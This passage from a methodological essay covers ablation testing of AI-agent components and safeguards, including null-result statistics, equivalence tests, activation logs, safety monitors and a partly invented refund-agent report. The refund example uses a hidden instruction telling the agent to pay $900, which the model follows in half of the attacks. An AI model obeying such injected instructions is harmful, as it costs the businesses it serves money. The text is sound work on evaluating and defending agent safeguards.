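At the stricter setting, Gemini agents could spend 40% of a calm hour unable to place new orders. The looser setting blocks them for less time and, together with the hard limits, still kept the fall in each shock within 1.5 points of what it was without agents. An ablation in a calm market would measure the halts but not this protection.

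Real markets could produce more false halts than the simulation, because real prices make large jumps more often than the normal distribution used to simulate price changes predicts. The number of halts also doesn't measure their financial cost, which depends on what the blocked trades would have earned. With the fast path and hard limits on, Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, partly because the position cap blocked purchases. With a higher cap, trading returned to 9.8%. Whether the halts are worth accepting also depends on how often crashes occur, which a simulation can't measure.

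### One crisis is one observation

A team could run an agent a hundred times through the crash of March 2020 and measure very precisely how a control performed in that crash, but it would still have data from only one crisis. The 0.42 standard deviation in CLQT has the same limitation. It measures how much the model's choices vary between runs through the same market year, and doesn't include how much the results would vary from year to year.

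A control that was as likely to do harm as good would still help in a single crisis half the time. It would help in all five of five independent crises only about 3% of the time, but few markets have five comparable crises with good data.

Testing more stocks in the same crisis adds less evidence than it seems to, because stocks tend to fall together. Xue found an average correlation of 0.219 (ignoring signs) among 51 US stocks, and took its reciprocal to estimate that they carried about as much independent information as 4.6 unrelated stocks. If the correlation rose to 0.7 in a crash, the same calculation would give about 1.4 unrelated stocks.

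Because crises are rare, it is also easy to tune a control too closely to past ones. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings on one historical crash, and chance moves each result by about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best setting will look about 3.7 points better than it is. The team can reduce this bias by choosing the setting on earlier data and testing it on a later crisis. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading-agent studies and found that 50 reported splitting their data by time, which helps here only if the later data contains a crisis.

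Language models add another problem, because they may have memorized past crises from their training data. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false report that had moved real markets in 2013. The model sold in only 28% of its decisions, and most of its other replies identified the report as a hoax. When the researchers changed one identifying detail, it sold in 96% of its decisions. The original test had made the model look far more cautious than it was. Qu and Chen avoided this problem by starting their test after their model's training data ended, but that left them with a single calm year.

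Simulated shocks avoid some of these limits. A team can vary their size, speed and cause, repeat each one with and without a control, and let prices respond to the agents' trades. But a control can also be overtuned to a simulator, and a fast path will do well against the sudden falls it was built for. I would choose the fast path's trigger using one set of simulated shocks, then test it on different kinds, including a slow decline, and on a historical crisis not used for tuning.

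## Published null results and the statistics they need

Qu and Chen's ablation found no benefit from news data in a trading agent, but they advised keeping it for periods of stress. Other developers must also decide whether to keep a component after a *null result*, a measured effect too small to distinguish from zero. Four studies from 2026 reported null results for checks, retries and similar supporting components. These results arose for several of the seven reasons for a measured zero, and most are weaker evidence than they first appear.

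### Three components kept without a test

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) describes a system that turns a university's policies into rules that software can check. A language model first classifies each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or none of these. Later stages translate the sentence into a logical formula and then into a check on the university's data. The researchers removed six supporting components one at a time and mainly measured how often the model's classifications agreed with those of a simple pattern-matching program.

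| Version | Rules found | Agreement | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 443 | 82.6% | 35 minutes |
| No hints for the classifier | 442 | 83.0% | 95 minutes |
| No second opinion on classifications | 445 | 82.5% | 47 minutes |
| No retry of failed formulas | 445 | 82.5% | 36 minutes |
| No fallback for failed formulas | 445 | 82.5% | 36 minutes |
| No filter for ambiguous uses of "may" | 499 | 78.4% | 52 minutes |

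(Without the sixth component, which screens out irrelevant sentences, the run did not finish within two hours.)

Kaewsawee and colleagues put the normal variation between runs at about 3 rules and 0.5 points of agreement. Removing the hints, the second opinion or the retry changed the results by less than that, but they kept all three. They suggest that the retry catches rare failures that this measure misses, and that the second opinion helps with hostile inputs. They gave no evidence for either claim, such as a formula that a retry had rescued or a test with hostile inputs. They gave no reason for keeping the hints, though the run without them took almost three times as long. The hints may save time, but the times look noisy, since the run without the second opinion took 12 minutes longer when it should have been faster.

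The fallback shows how much the choice of measure matters. It takes over when the system can't produce a valid formula, and removing it lost 82 of the 443 rules from the final output. Yet its results in the table are the same as the retry's. Both components act after classification, so neither can affect classification agreement. The researchers recognized the fallback's value only because they also counted the finished rules. They could have tested the retry similarly, by counting the formulas it repaired.

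Comparing an effect with the variation between runs is good practice, but the paper doesn't describe the runs behind its figures of 3 rules and 0.5 points. A team can measure this variation by running the unchanged system several times and calculating the standard deviation of its score. Two single runs will differ by more than 2.8 standard deviations about 5% of the time by chance alone. Averaging four runs of each version halves that threshold.

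### An error that never occurred

Repeated runs are useful only if something can vary between them. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested five versions of a question-answering agent in 47 runs, with settings that removed nearly all randomness. One version answered eight of ten questions correctly, but these were five questions asked twice. The second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the result is effectively four out of five.

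The study was meant to test language-model judges that look for silent errors, which are wrong answers given with no sign of trouble. No silent errors occurred. The versions without checks kept calling tools until they reached a step or token limit, so they never gave an answer. Afoud and Wu therefore describe their hypothesis about silent errors as untested.

The judges still rejected three results and all five plans they reviewed. One rejection led to a correction, but it only fixed an unfilled placeholder, which the researchers later caught with three lines of ordinary code. An activation log would have recorded these rejections, even though the test never included the error the judges were there to catch. A team therefore needs to count target errors as well as activations.

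In exploratory runs with larger models, silent errors did occur, and the judge rejected some that the fixed checks had missed. Afoud and Wu published no counts for these runs, so although the runs suggest where to test the judge next, we can't use them to estimate how much it would help.

### How common can an unseen event be?

If an event has probability *r* in each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *r*, at 95% confidence:

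upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For *n* = 300, it gives 3/300, or 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 cases would still contain no events about 5% of the time.

Suppose the refund agent's cap never activates in 300 ordinary requests. Its activation rate could still be as high as 1%. If each activation saves $400, the cap could save up to $4 per request on average, which is substantial.

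Kaewsawee and colleagues used the exact formula for a different question. They looked for rules too complex for their system's type of logic and found none among 443, which gives an upper bound of 0.67% on the share of such rules. In the VReAct study, the agents gave 13 answers, all correct. Even if these were independent trials, up to 21% of answers could be silent errors, and the repeated runs make the true bound higher.

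The bound also requires that the cases resemble those the team cares about and that someone would recognize the event if it occurred. The 443 rules came from one university, so they are weak evidence about other institutions. The researchers acknowledge that their search patterns and manual review could have missed a complex rule.

### Twenty successes out of 22, or out of 24

In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) tested a four-stage pipeline (plan, execute, verify, recover) for small language models. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the full pipeline completed 20 of 24 tasks (83.3%). Without verification and recovery, it also completed 20 tasks, but two others had no score after an error in the run, so the success rate was calculated from 22 tasks and rose by 7.6 percentage points to 90.9%.

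Cho traced the reversal to a search service that was limiting requests. Three of the tasks required a web search, and all three failed for this reason in the full pipeline's run. In the run without verification, one search succeeded. The published figures imply that the two unscored tasks were the other searches. On the 21 tasks that didn't require a search, the full pipeline completed 20 and the pipeline without verification completed 19.

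A fair comparison uses only the 22 tasks scored in both runs. Each version completed 20 of them, so the apparent advantage of removing verification disappears. This doesn't show that verification is useless, because each task ran only once and a single task changes the result by almost 5 percentage points.

The study's positive findings have the same weakness. Cho credits planning and recovery with 24.7% each of the pipeline's total gain. That gain was four tasks, from 16 to 20, so each share represents one task. The task credited to planning required a summary of at most 200 characters. The model wrote 193 characters with the planning stage and 248 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the task 20 times each with and without planning would help show whether it was.

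### What a p-value of 1.0 leaves open

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the component has no effect. A low p-value is evidence against "no effect". A high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large effect.

Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, provide a striking example. Their pipeline turns written access policies, such as who may edit a patient's record, into a form that software can enforce. A retrieval step gives the language model background information for each sentence. The researchers removed this step from a single-model version and tested it on policies for three systems:

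| System | Sentences | Correct with retrieval | Correct without | Change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iTrust (health records) | 234 | 58.5% | 58.5% | 0.0 points | 1.0 |
| CyberChair (conferences) | 54 | 87.0% | 85.2% | −1.9 points | 1.0 |
| IBM (course registration) | 75 | 58.7% | 60.0% | +1.3 points | 1.0 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, a *paired test* for two versions that process the same cases. It uses only the sentences that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If retrieval has no effect, about half of these sentences should favor each version. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

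When the gains and losses are equal or differ by one, the exact test gives a p-value of 1.0, however many sentences changed. The net gain of one sentence on the IBM policies could come from one changed sentence or from 11 gains and 10 losses. In the second case, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −11 to +13 points, so retrieval could be worth 11 points despite the p-value of 1.0.

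Pairing can also make a test much more sensitive. When Habib and colleagues removed a different step, which rewrites ambiguous sentences, accuracy on iTrust fell from 58.5% to 51.3%, with a p-value of 0.002. The published figures imply that about 28 sentences switched between right and wrong, with 17 more becoming wrong than becoming right. If the two versions had processed different sets of 234 sentences, the same percentages would have given a p-value of about 0.11.

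### The smallest effect a test could detect

With fewer than six changed cases, McNemar's test cannot reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, even if all the changes go in the same direction. The chance that six coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, but for five tosses it is about 6%. Six of the 54 CyberChair sentences are 11 percentage points, so no smaller effect could have been significant. The minimum is 8 points for IBM and 2.6 points for iTrust.

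Researchers usually report the *smallest detectable effect*, the size of effect that a test would find 80% of the time. It is roughly 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. A test could also detect somewhat smaller effects with luck.

The refund agent's engineers could expect the cap to activate six times in about 3,000 random requests, or in only 24 stressed ones. All six activations would have to improve the outcome.

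### A null result that depends on the model version

With an earlier version of the same language model, removing retrieval lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on CyberChair and 62.4 points on iTrust. Habib and colleagues suggest that the newer version already contains much of the knowledge that retrieval used to supply, and they describe their pipeline's layers as "insurance" against a weaker model.

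| Correct answers | Earlier version, with retrieval | Earlier version, without | Newer version, with retrieval | Newer version, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberChair | 83.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| iTrust | 80.8% | 18.4% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

The CyberChair results fit that explanation well. The iTrust results fit only partly, because the newer version did much better than the earlier one without retrieval but much worse with it. The newer version may contain more relevant knowledge but make poorer use of the retrieved text. The two removals may also have differed. The researchers attribute one error pattern in the earlier runs to a missing glossary, which the newer test left in the prompt.

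Combining several models and refining their answers gave a more stable benefit. With the earlier version, the full pipeline scored 13 to 19 points higher than the single model, and it still scored well above the newer version.

A null result for a component should therefore include the exact model version tested. If a team removed retrieval after the newer test and then switched to a model similar to the earlier version, its pipeline could lose most of its accuracy. As with BARBICAN's arbitrator, the test needs repeating after every model change.

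### Showing that an effect is small

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first declare a margin, the largest effect they consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is above the negative margin and below the positive margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin.

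Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a margin of 2 percentage points to study how the software around a language model affects its scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras considered 2 points the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and registered that choice before collecting the data. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of software:

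- *ReAct*, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, changed the average safety score by −0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.19 to −0.30.
- A *multi-agent* version, which adds a critic, also changed it by −0.8 points, with an interval from −1.37 to −0.28.
- *Map-reduce*, which splits each question into parts, changed it by −7.3 points.

The first two intervals exclude zero, so those effects are statistically significant. Both intervals also fit inside the margin, so the effects are too small to matter and count as equivalent to zero.

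The intervals are this narrow partly because the analysis accounted for the repeated questions. If Gringras had treated the direct answers and the ReAct answers as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for ReAct would have been −1.7 to +0.2 instead of −1.2 to −0.2. A single comparison, with 500 cases per group and a score of 90%, could have detected only drops of about 5.8 points or more.

Equivalence on average doesn't guarantee equivalence in each case. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of software and benchmark passed the test individually. The multi-agent version changed individual models' scores by −3.9 to +3.8 points, which partly cancelled out in the average.

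A null result is also more convincing with a *positive control*, a change that the test should detect. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories sway language models that apply fixed rules, for example to loan applications. The stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. This interval lies within their margin of 3 points, based on the tolerances institutions accept in lending, medical triage and grading.

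The positive control was a change to a decisive fact, such as raising a credit score from 672 to 700 when the minimum was 680. The models responded correctly in 82.2% of these cases, so the test could detect a change. In one scenario about a grade appeal, the rate was only 44.1%, which makes the null result there less convincing. In an ablation, the positive control could be removing a part known to matter, such as the refund agent's retrieval step.

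Engineers need to choose the margin carefully when the component is a safeguard. The refund cap, for example, can add at most 0.2 percentage points to the share of correct decisions. With a margin of 2 points, a large enough test on ordinary requests would lead them to call any such cap negligible, even one that prevents ruinous losses. They should instead set the margin for stressed requests, or in dollars lost.

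### Four significant removals and no ranking

Significant results can also support less than they seem to. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, removed four components, one at a time, from an AI agent that carries out research and writes papers. Language-model judges scored the papers from 1 to 10. The table shows how far the average score fell with each of three models running the agent:

| Component removed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average |
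| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared record of hypotheses and evidence | 1.32 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Independent controller | 1.82 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Access to external tools | 1.37 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Reflection on failures | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Each average covers 30 matched pairs of papers (ten tasks with three models). The researchers used a paired permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the 30 differences many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. Running four tests raises the probability that at least one will be significant by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. All four removals still lowered the score significantly.

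Woo and colleagues compared the drops from removing each component and found no reliable differences, so the results don't show that reflection is the least important. Showing that two effects both differ from zero doesn't show that they differ from each other, which requires a separate test. The order of the drops also depends on the model. Removing the controller caused the largest drop with Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with Sonnet 4.6.

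The drops add up to about 4.3 points, more than the 3.6 points between the full system's average of 4.6 and the bottom of the scale. They therefore can't be shares of a total, and the components must depend on one another.

### Four ways to word a null result

Woo and colleagues also word a null result carefully. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated 317 fabrications and similar errors in YouRA's papers and 298 in those of a rival system. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 45 fewer in YouRA's papers to 86 more, with a p-value of 0.571. The comparison was inconclusive, and they describe it as "absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence of equivalence".

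| Wording | When the evidence permits it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Not triggered" | The component never acted, or the problem it targets never arose | The VReAct agents gave no confidently wrong answers, so the test did not show whether the judge catches them. |
| "No effect larger than the margin" | The 90% interval lies inside a margin declared in advance | ReAct changed the average safety score by less than 2 points across these models and benchmarks. |
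| "Inconclusive" | The component had a chance to help, but the interval includes effects large enough to matter | With and without verification, Cho's pipeline completed 20 of the 22 tasks scored in both runs. |
| "Not measured by this metric" | The component affects something that the score leaves out | Agreement on classifications cannot show whether PolicyKG's retry repairs formulas. |

A team should check the metric and the activation log before it calculates an interval. If a component never acts and the system is otherwise deterministic, the interval shrinks to exactly zero and fits inside any margin, even though the test provides no evidence about what the component does when it acts.

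## A study design and report format built from the cases

A team that looks at its metric and activation log only after an ablation may have to run it again. It can make most of the important decisions beforehand, in this order:

1. Write down what each part is for and which metric should get worse without it.
2. Choose the ordinary and stress cases before seeing any results.
3. Run the full system and log when each part acts.
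4. Switch off one part at a time, and state what then happens to its inputs.
5. Put the part back and fix its answer to each constant in turn, as in the prompt-injection gateway.
6. Remove suspected backups together.
7. Repeat the runs, including runs of the unchanged system.
8. Classify each part, then compare its benefit with its cost.

### Predict what will get worse

If a team writes down what it expects before removing a component, the result can show that the team was wrong. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) named a metric for each of four removals. Their system uses a language model surrounded by fixed controls to decide simulated bank cases, and it can defer a case to a human reviewer.

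| What they removed | Metric expected to worsen | Full system | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check on the quality of written reasons | Deferrals with empty reasons | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Outside control over the list of options | Decisions that change when the case is reworded | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Secrecy of the random seed | Sensitivity to the seed (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.071 |
| Option to defer | Cases with missing data that the system newly flags | 55.0% | 50.0% |

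Two metrics got worse as predicted, one improved and one barely moved, yet the paper concludes that every control is necessary. Even the two successful predictions are weak evidence. The last row amounts to three cases out of 60, and the change in the first row is smaller than the standard deviation the paper gives for that metric. The study also never switched off the fixed rules that decide about a third of the cases, although it attributes most of the system's advantage to them. The paper does include its predictions, so readers can see which ones failed.

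### A matrix of parts and scenarios

Predictions for several parts can go in a matrix, with a row for each part and a column for each kind of scenario. Sohail and Haider (2026) planned such a matrix in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* for an assistant that operates business software. Three of the assistant's safety layers can be switched off: a filter that hides actions the user may not take, a check for missing or invalid data, and a confirmation step for sensitive tasks. They wrote 25 scenarios in seven families, such as forbidden requests and ambiguous names, and recorded the correct outcome of each in advance.

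They have not yet run the matrix and have compared only two versions of the system. The full system completed 23 of 25 tasks with no unsafe action. The version without any of the three layers completed 17 and changed the wrong client's records twice. The paper reports as confirmed that removing each layer increased only that layer's type of failure, but only runs with one layer off could show that.

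The existing runs suggest that one layer, the filter, has a backup. Without the filter, three forbidden requests reached the business software, but its own permission check rejected them all. A team that removed only the filter and counted unsafe actions would probably see no effect.

Testing every layer on every scenario is safer than testing each layer only on the scenarios it targets, as one part of the plan would, because a layer can matter in unexpected places. In Sohail and Haider's study, the assistant completed 67% of its multi-step tasks with the layers on and none with them off. They think the confirmation step had helped by slowing the assistant down.

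For the refund agent, suppose the shop has added a sixth part, a fraud check that reads each customer's refund history. It looks for people who stay under the $500 cap by making several false claims, worth $2,000 in total. The engineers might predict:

| Part removed | Ordinary requests | Hidden instruction to pay $900 | Repeated false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Fewer correct decisions | No change | No change |
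| Retrieval | Fewer correct decisions | More money lost | No change |
| Cap | No change | More money lost | No change |
| Fallback | Slightly more money lost | More money lost | No change |
| Fraud check | No change | No change | More money lost |

Retrieval is in the attack column because the fallback compares drafts with the retrieved policy. Ideally, someone who did not build the parts would write the stress cases.

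### Activation profiles

An activation rate depends on whether the team counts steps or episodes. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that follows a person among similar-looking people. A gate slows the robot when a learned score indicates a high risk of collision. The gate acted on only 1.6% of steps, but it acted at least once in 31% of episodes. It lowered the share of episodes ending in a collision from 13.8% to 9.8%.

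An activation profile should use the same unit as the score, because a part's activation rate limits its average effect. The gate acted in 31% of episodes and 1.6% of steps. The researchers counted collisions per episode, so the gate could change the collision rate by at most 31 percentage points. Counting steps would give a limit of 1.6 points, less than half of the gate's actual effect. The profile should also list each condition separately. The gate never acted in scenes with a single person to follow, so those scenes provide no evidence about it.

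The log should not also serve as the score. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built safety monitors for laboratory robots. In ordinary simulated tasks, the monitors intervened on at most 0.5% of steps, and the safety software itself counted the violations. A monitor that fails to recognize a violation will also fail to count it. The researchers therefore tested the modules in a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behavior, with a separate program as the judge. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised task success from 10% to 40%. (Every success rate in this test is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only about ten episodes.)

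The profile should also describe the inputs that reach each part. A simulation in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* reproduced the gateway's result with public classifiers whenever the earlier layers passed on almost nothing but attacks.

### Controls, backups and repeats

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the gate's timing mattered. When they slowed the robot as often as the gate did but at random moments, 13.7% of episodes ended in a collision, almost the same as with no gate. If random slowing had worked as well as the gate, the risk score would have added nothing. The score used the simulator's own identification of people, however, and with a learned detector the gate's benefit shrank to about one point, which is within the noise. If the refund agent's fallback refers 4% of requests to an employee, its engineers could refer a random 4% instead and see whether the fallback does better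 than random referral.

Single removals also need a follow-up when components may compensate for each other. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with 15 components. At moderate load, 14 of the 15 single removals appeared to do no harm, while under stress 10 of the 15 met the paper's criterion for an effect. The paper attributes this difference to components compensating for each other at moderate load. Removing several together at that load would test this explanation directly. If only a few components are suspected of compensating, a team can use a small factorial design.

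Repeated runs of the unchanged system show how large a difference chance can produce. When Lyu and colleagues compared identical versions of the robot, the average difference in collisions was 0.3 points, compared with 3.8 points for the gate. But single comparisons of identical versions differed by up to 1.4 points in collisions and 2.7 in success. In one of them, the 95% interval for success excluded zero because it accounted for variation between episodes but not between repeated runs. The researchers therefore call effects of that size unresolved. Their caution was justified, since a 0.6-point reduction in collisions in another setting almost disappeared when they repeated the evaluation.

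### Six outcomes

With these results, a team can place each part in one of six categories:

| Outcome | Evidence needed | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load-bearing | Removal worsens results under ordinary conditions | Keep it |
| Safety reserve | Removal changes little under ordinary conditions but worsens results under a named stress condition | Compare its benefit with its cost |
| Backed up | Removing it alone changes little, but removing its backup too does clear damage that losing the backup alone does not | Keep at least one of the two |
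| Harmful | Removal improves results by more than the noise | Repair or remove it, unless it is worth more under stress |
| No use found | It acted and had a chance to help, but every effect lay within a margin declared in advance, even with suspected backups removed | Remove it, and keep a way to restore it |
| Untested | It never acted, its target problem never arose, the metric could not show its benefit, or the interval was too wide | Build a better test |

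The margin for "no use found" requires an equivalence test.

"Untested" will probably be the most common result at first. It fits the routine-day result for AURA's step for inferring intent. Li and colleagues found that removing the step on those days did no harm and made each reply 1.3 seconds faster. It also fits the news data in Qu and Chen's trading agent, which they tested only in a calm year.

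### A sample report for the refund agent

The numbers in this report are invented. The ordinary set has 1,000 requests. The stress set for most parts has 200 attacks, each with a hidden instruction to pay $900 for an $80 item. The model follows the instruction in half of the attacks, and the fallback catches half of those cases. The stress set for the fraud check has 50 frauds. Each result gives the share of cases in which the part acted, then the effect of removing it, with a 95% interval in parentheses. Losses are averages per request, or per fraud for the fraud check.

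| Part removed | Meaning of "off" | Ordinary requests | Stress cases | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Every message counts as a refund request | Acted in 0%; no change | Acted in 0%; no change | Untested |
| Retrieval | The model drafts without the policy | 100%; 18 points fewer correct decisions (15 to 21) | 100%; $63 more lost ($42 to $84) | Load-bearing |
| Cap | The agent pays every draft in full | 0.1%; $0.02 more lost (one activation, so no interval) | 50%; $100 more lost ($76 to $124) | Safety reserve |
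| Fallback | The agent pays doubtful drafts | 4%; $0.30 more lost ($0.11 to $0.49) | 25%; $105 more lost ($80 to $130) | Load-bearing |
| Cap and fallback | Both of the above | 4.1%; $0.32 more lost ($0.13 to $0.51) | 50%; $305 more lost ($258 to $352) | Keep both |
| Fraud check | Nobody reads the refund history | 0%; no change | 80%; $1,600 more lost ($1,340 to $1,780) | Safety reserve |

The classifier's result contradicts the prediction. The activation log shows that the classifier had nothing to reject, because the engineers had collected only refund requests. They need to add other kinds of messages and run the test again.

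Removing the cap and the fallback together costs $305 per attack, more than the $205 total from removing each separately. When both are missing, the agent pays $900 even in cases the fallback would have caught.

A real report should also give the exact model versions, the number of runs and the largest difference between runs of the unchanged system. For each part that makes a judgment, such as the fallback, it should include the results when that part's answer is held fixed.

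### Is a reserve worth its cost?

A safeguard pays for itself if:

event frequency × loss prevented per event > running cost per decision

The fraud check prevents 80% of a $2,000 loss, or $1,600 on average. Suppose it costs $0.027 per decision. The break-even frequency is then $0.027 / $1,600, or about 1 fraud in 59,000 decisions, and the check is worth running only if fraud is more common than that.

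The $1,600 estimate comes from the ablation, and its uncertainty matters little here because the break-even frequency ranges only from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 66,000 across the reported interval. But the ablation can't measure the true frequency, because the engineers decided how many frauds to put in the test. If the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, the check saves 16 cents per decision, about six times its cost. If it is 1 in a million, the check saves 0.16 cents, about a seventeenth of its cost. Risk achievement worth, the measure from nuclear plants, also depends on this unknown frequency.

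The shop can estimate the frequency from past incidents, or let the check flag live requests without blocking them and have people review the flags. If about 178,000 decisions pass without a fraud, the formula for unseen events gives 95% confidence that the frequency is below the break-even point. Even then, fraud may become more common once people learn that the check is gone.

Running costs include false alarms. The fraud check raised none in 1,000 ordinary requests, but the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if each false alarm cost $5 in staff time and goodwill, false alarms would add 1.5 cents per decision and move the break-even point to about 1 in 38,000.

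When people could be hurt, a simple comparison of costs and benefits is too lenient. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lets a company reject a safety measure only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In its example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth about £9,300 at 2003 values, but because the consequences are so severe, the company might reasonably have to spend ten times as much, about £93,000. HSE also usually expects a sensitivity analysis before a company rejects a measure as too expensive, since the frequency and severity of rare accidents are hard to estimate.

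The simple rule also treats one loss of $2 million the same as a thousand losses of $2,000, which is wrong for a shop that could not survive the single large loss.

### The case for removal

Keeping every part can also lower performance. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided OpenHands, an AI agent, into 27 modules, including tools, instructions and supporting mechanisms. On GAIA, a benchmark of general questions, removing 24 modules raised the success rate from 29.4% to 35.0%. Removing the remaining three as well lowered it to 14.4%.

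The gain is probably an overestimate, because 35% was the best result among several reduced versions on the same tasks. The method could also discard a useful reserve, because it protects a module only if removing it does significantly more harm than a typical removal, judged from one run of each of 50 tasks. A guard against a rare failure would almost never pass that test. However, Gao and colleagues then ran the reduced agents on new tasks, which tested the removals together, and they claim redundancy only for the kinds of tasks they evaluated. Removing modules also does not always save money. An agent that searches scientific papers used more text with 15 modules removed than the full version did.

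Parts can also become obsolete. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described simplifying a system of agents that builds software. Each part reflected an assumption about something the model could not do alone. A drastic cut made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, now several versions old, the system no longer needed to divide the work into short stages. A separate agent that tested the software was still worth including, but only for tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

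Teams should therefore keep a part that is supposed to help with every input only if tests show that it does, and they should repeat the tests after each major model upgrade. Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard against serious harm should bear the burden of proof. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a withdrawn note for inspectors of hazardous sites, treated relaxing a control as exceptional. One example of a sufficient reason was new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought. That standard suits a chemical plant better than a refund agent, because most of a refund agent's mistakes cost only money.

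### When to retire a safeguard

Any of four findings would be a good reason to retire a safeguard:

- It fails at its own job, as a cap set at $1 million would in the attack test.
- The danger has gone. If the shop stopped paying refunds above $100 automatically, the cap would have nothing left to do.
- Another part does the same work, still does it when the first is missing, and is unlikely to fail for the same reason.
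- It costs more than it saves even at the highest plausible event frequency.

The team can then disconnect the safeguard but leave it running for a while, so that the log shows when it would have acted.

Without such rules, people could defend any useless part by calling it a reserve, because someone can always imagine an emergency that nobody has tested. A part should be called a reserve only if it passes a test that it could have failed. For the cap, the engineers might write down a prediction that removing it will raise the average loss by at least $50 when an attack asks for $900. They should also set a date for the test. If the loss rises by clearly less than $50, the cap loses the label, and its defenders can't restore it just by naming a different emergency.

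If nobody has built the test by that date, the part remains "untested", and someone has to justify keeping it on other grounds, such as a legal requirement. The team should also confirm any success on new cases, since it could have been luck.
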